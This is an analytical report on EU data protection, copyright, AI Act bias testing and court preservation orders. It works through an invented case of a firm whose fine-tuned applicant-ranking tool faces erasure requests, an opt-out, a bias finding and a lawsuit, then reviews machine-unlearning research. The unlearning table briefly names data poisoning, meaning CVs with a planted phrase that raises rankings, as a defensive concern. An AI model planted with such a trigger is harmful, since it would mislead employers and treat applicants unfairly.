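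Publishers benefit from a public list because they want every developer to see their objection. A public list of private individuals would draw attention to the information they had asked companies to forget. A developer that downloads an old Common Crawl archive in December 2026 can check it against the public list of publishers, but it has to check the archive against its own secret list to keep the nurse's profile out.

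## One model under all four demands: a worked case

In this invented case, one company faces all four demands within five months. The case is set in 2028, when the high-risk rules already apply to recruitment tools, and assumes that the law otherwise stays as it was on 6 December 2026.

The software firm downloads a general-purpose model with published weights and adapts it to rank applicants for nursing jobs by training a small add-on module, which leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains the module on 3,000 articles about wards and careers and 12,000 past applications from the recruitment agency. The firm scrapes the articles on 10 January from the website of a nursing magazine, which has no opt-out that day. Each application has a label showing whether recruiters thought the applicant suitable, and the nurse's 2026 application is labelled unsuitable. We assume that applicants knew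 about this use of their applications and that the firm relies on legitimate interest.

Training the module takes one night on a rented server, and the firm plans a new version every quarter. Version 1 goes on sale on 1 March. The agency uses it over the internet, so only the firm has a copy of the module.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of such a tool. Software extracts job titles and dates from a CV, converts them into a vector (a list of numbers), scores the vector against the job description and ranks the applicants. The firm therefore has the nurse's CV, the extracted fields and the vector, plus nightly backups of all three, which it overwrites after 90 days. The module may also have retained information about her, and the original model may have retained information from her newspaper profile.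 Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a compliance checklist for companies in this position. They point out that such a company is responsible for the whole system's compliance, although it may not get the technical information it needs from the original model's developer.

### 3 April: the magazine opts out

The magazine updates its robots.txt file to refuse AI training. The copies made in January were lawful, so version 1 stays on sale. Retraining in June would make new copies, which now need permission. The firm therefore deletes the articles on 10 April and will train version 2 without them.

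This depends on the Copyright Directive, and probably on no other law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but one night of fine-tuning is far too little to make the firm such a provider.

Before deleting the articles, the firm checks whether version 1 can continue them word for word and finds that it cannot. If it could, version 1 would itself be an infringing copy under the Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI*, and the firm could not wait until June to withdraw it. The firm keeps the articles' addresses, the crawl date and January's robots.txt file, which together show that it copied the articles in time.

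The magazine does not get everything it might want. Its articles continue to influence version 1 until June, and the original model may have learned from them too. The firm cannot find out whether it did, because the developer's public summary lists only the largest sites.

### 2 May: the nurse asks for erasure

The nurse objects to the use of her application and asks the firm to erase it. The firm must answer by 2 June. A large developer might cite the cost of retraining, as the CNIL allows, but this firm can't, because retraining takes one night on a server and a new version is due on 1 June anyway. The firm deletes her CV, the extracted fields and the vector on 24 May, then trains version 2 without her application or the magazine's articles.

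Version 2 has to start from the original model. Many companies update a model by continuing to train the previous version, and Graßhoff and colleagues point out that each version then depends on all the training data used before it. If the firm did this, version 2 would inherit whatever version 1 had learned from the nurse.

The firm also has to look for near-copies. A fingerprint comparison finds an almost identical CV that the nurse submitted with a 2025 application. Near-copies are a worse problem for developers who use approximate unlearning. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested existing methods on datasets with similar items and found them inconsistent with unlearning's original definition.

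Under the AI Act, retraining can require a new conformity assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The firm can avoid a new assessment by describing its quarterly retraining in the first one. A provider whose older tool is exempt from the high-risk rules could lose the exemption if retraining changed the tool's design. Leaving out one application hardly changes a design, but a reluctant provider could use the risk as a reason to postpone.

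The firm cannot rule out that version 1 retained something about the nurse, so it deletes that version on 1 June. It keeps a note of her request and the documentation of version 1, which describes the 12,000 applications without naming anyone. Her newspaper profile may still be in the original model, and the firm refers her to that model's developer. The profile is very unlikely to come out through this tool, because the agency sees only scores and rankings.

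She would have done better to ask for a copy first. The CNIL recommends that the copy include annotations, so she would have seen the label "unsuitable" and could have contested it.

### 20 June: a gap between districts

The firm tests version 2 on 800 applicants whom recruiters had judged suitable and whose files it had kept out of training. The tool rejects 29% of those from two districts of the city and 21.5% of the rest. The gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably not chance, but its cause is unclear. The tool might be marking applicants down for long commutes. More people from ethnic minorities live in the two districts, so it might also be marking applicants down for foreign schools or names.

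Article 4a of the AI Act allows the firm to use ethnicity data only if other data is not enough, so the firm first tries invented CVs. Pairs that differ only in the address get the same score, which rules out the commute as an explanation. The firm then needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. The agency may not give the firm a list, so it sends the applicants a link to the firm's questionnaire. This example assumes that all 800 answer, though in practice some would not.

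| Suitable applicants whom the tool rejected | Ethnic minorities | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Two districts | 42 of 120 (35%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Elsewhere | 21 of 60 (35%) | 108 of 540 (20%) |

The tool rejects minority applicants at the same higher rate in both districts. The districts' overall rejection rates differ only because more minority applicants live in the first. The 15-point gap is almost four standard errors.

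Recital 9 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* treats correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers the use of ethnic origin in a similar recruitment scenario lawful if the company meets every condition, but unlawful under both laws if the company then uses the data for another purpose. The firm therefore cannot turn the answers into a diversity report for the agency.

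The firm traces the gap to one branch of the agency, whose recruiters had turned down minority applicants unusually often. The tool learned this pattern from the labels. According to *It's complicated* (2025), Article 10(2)(g) requires more than technical measures, so the firm asks recruiters from other branches to reassess the branch's 900 old applications. It plans to train version 3 on the new labels for 1 September, check the gap again and delete the answers.

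The firm will keep only the totals in the table, the test program, the access log and the written reasons for using ethnicity data. It will need new volunteers for next year's test. The correction does not help the people whom earlier versions of the model wrongly rejected.

### 14 August: a court orders the firm to keep its files

A care assistant whom version 1 ranked low in April sues the agency and the firm for ethnic discrimination. A court in an EU country orders the firm to preserve its training files, every version of the tool and all its bias tests. The order covers the nurse's application.

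The firm deleted the live copies in May, but the backup from 23 May still contains the data. That backup is due to be overwritten in a week, which the order prohibits. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations lets the firm keep the backup, so the firm moves it to a locked store. It should also tell the nurse that it will keep a copy of her application, which she asked it to erase, until the lawsuit ends.

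Version 1, which ranked the claimant, is gone, and the firm cannot recreate it exactly because the magazine's articles had disappeared from the backups by 8 July. The firm still has the event logs from April, which show her score. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none, so the loss of version 1 may hurt the defence more than her claim.

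The ethnicity answers are harder. Article 4a requires the firm to delete them once it has corrected the bias, and bars other parties from seeing them. The court wants them kept, and the claimant's lawyers want to read them. The firm could argue that these conditions govern only bias testing, and that it can keep the answers for a lawsuit under a separate GDPR exception for sensitive data needed in legal claims. This seems plausible because recital 9 ties Article 4a to only one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data. But Article 4a makes no exception for lawsuits, and the applicants answered expecting deletion.

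No court appears to have decided the point. The EDPB and EDPS said in their opinion on the AI omnibus that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and those guidelines would be the place to address the question. In the meantime, the firm can offer the court the totals, which show the gap without identifying anyone.

### If the court order comes first

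Now suppose the care assistant sues earlier and the order arrives on 20 April, twelve days before the nurse's request.

| What the firm holds | Request on 2 May, order on 14 August | Order on 20 April, request on 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's CV, extracted fields and vector | Deleted on 24 May | In a locked store until the lawsuit ends |
| Backups that contain them | Kept from 14 August, a week before the last one would have gone | Kept from 20 April |
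| The magazine's articles | Gone from the backups by 8 July | Still in the backups |
| Version 1 | Deleted on 1 June | Out of service from 1 June, kept as evidence |
| Version 2 | Trained without her application | Trained without her application |

Version 2 is the same in both cases because the order requires the firm to store the nurse's application, and nothing in the lawsuit requires training on it. She gets the same protection when the tool is used, but has to wait, perhaps for years, for the firm to delete the stored copies.

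The firm must also change its answer to her, telling her by 2 June that it has taken her application out of training, that it refuses for now to delete the stored copies, and that she can complain to an authority. When the case ends, it must delete the copies without waiting for a second request. It should record her request with the case number, or it will probably forget to delete them.

The magazine is worse off, because its articles stay in the frozen backups. Whether the firm may keep them there depends on national copyright law.

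### The six pairs

| Pair of demands | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure and records | Settled by a legal exception | The GDPR lets the firm keep what an EU court order or a legal claim requires, and the ordinary documentation does not name the nurse |
| Erasure and opt-out | Settled by a technique | Both call for deletion, and a suppression list of codes and blocked sites stops the next crawl from undoing it |
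| Opt-out and records | Settled by a technique | Addresses, dates and the old robots.txt file prove compliance without the articles; a court order covering the articles themselves depends on national law |
| Opt-out and bias testing | Settled by a technique | The firm can test and correct the tool with other data |
| Erasure and bias testing | Unsettled | One request barely affects a test, but no rule fixes how many people can leave a small group before the firm may refuse |
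| Bias testing and records | Unsettled | Article 4a requires the firm to delete the ethnicity answers, and the court order requires it to keep them |

The fifth pair caused the firm no problem because only one applicant asked for erasure. If 90 of the 180 minority applicants in the test had asked before the firm computed its totals, it could have argued that the test required their data, but it would have been guessing how many applicants the test needed.

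### What unlearning might do for the AI Act

The firm never used approximate unlearning because it had trained only a small module, which it could retrain overnight. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, looked for duties in the AI Act that unlearning could help companies meet when retraining is too expensive. They count only techniques that change a model's weights, which excludes output filters. They set aside the GDPR, which others had covered, and Article 10 of the AI Act, which they interpret as a rule about datasets, so changing a trained model cannot satisfy it. Six uses remain, shown here with invented examples for the ranking tool.

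| Use (AI Act articles) | What the tool might forget | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (9, 15) | Applications with wrong labels | Finding the wrong ones |
| Bias (9, 55) | The biased branch's decisions | Finding the data that cause the bias; removal cannot supply missing data |
| Attacks on confidential data (9, 15, 55) | The nurse's newspaper profile | No guarantee against new attacks; memorised data are hard to locate |
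| Poisoned data (15, 55) | CVs with a planted phrase that raises the ranking | Finding them; current methods mostly fail |
| Other harmful outputs (9, 55) | Stereotypes about foreign nurses | An idea has no clear forget set, and a model can rebuild it from other data |
| Copyright (53) | The magazine's articles | Telling a copy from a similar text the model composed itself |

Marino and colleagues argue that a company fixing problems with accuracy and bias doesn't need to prove complete removal, because it can measure whether the results improve. The firm could do this with its table of wrong rejections. Marino and colleagues add that identifying only some of the bad data may be enough, though some studies suggest that partial removal can backfire.

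The case supports their main reservation about bias. Unlearning the branch's 900 decisions would have removed many minority applicants from the training data along with the bad labels, so the firm corrected the labels instead. If the gap had come from having too few minority applicants in the training data, there would have been nothing to unlearn. Unlearning also could not have revealed the gap, because finding it required ethnicity data.

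Later experiments make the trade-off on bias look worse. Marino and colleagues list unfairness as a possible side effect of approximate unlearning. De Min, Roy and colleagues have since shown that full retraining also causes it when one group deletes more data than others. One legal reason for using unlearning to reduce bias has also weakened. For general-purpose models, the position paper by Marino and colleagues relied on a draft of the EU's code of practice that counted large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final code of July 2025 does not include it among the four risks that signatories must always assess.

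On copyright, Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning cannot cure a breach of an opt-out, because the breach happens when the developer trains on the work. That still seems right. They see preventing infringing outputs as the remaining use of unlearning. The Munich judgment, issued a week after they posted their revised version on 4 November 2025, adds another use. Under its reasoning, the infringement lasts as long as the company keeps a model that has memorised the work, so removing the work would end that infringement, though it would not excuse past infringement.

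The revised *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* is more cautious than the first version. Its abstract attributes to others ("some argue") the hope that regulation will create new uses for unlearning. Cooper and colleagues (2025) go further in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, concluding that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control generative models because of mismatches between its goals and feasible methods.

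Later tests have most weakened the case for using unlearning against attacks on confidential data. Marino and colleagues consider differential privacy during training the safest protection, but a company that downloads a finished model, as the software firm does, cannot apply it to training that has already happened. For such companies they call approximate unlearning "a highly relevant option". If the firm made the model forget the nurse's profile and then fine-tuned it on 12,000 applications, the fine-tuning might bring the profile back, as Deeb and Roger found with other facts. The firm would have to unlearn after fine-tuning, repeat this for every quarterly version, and test each version in the compressed form that the agency uses.
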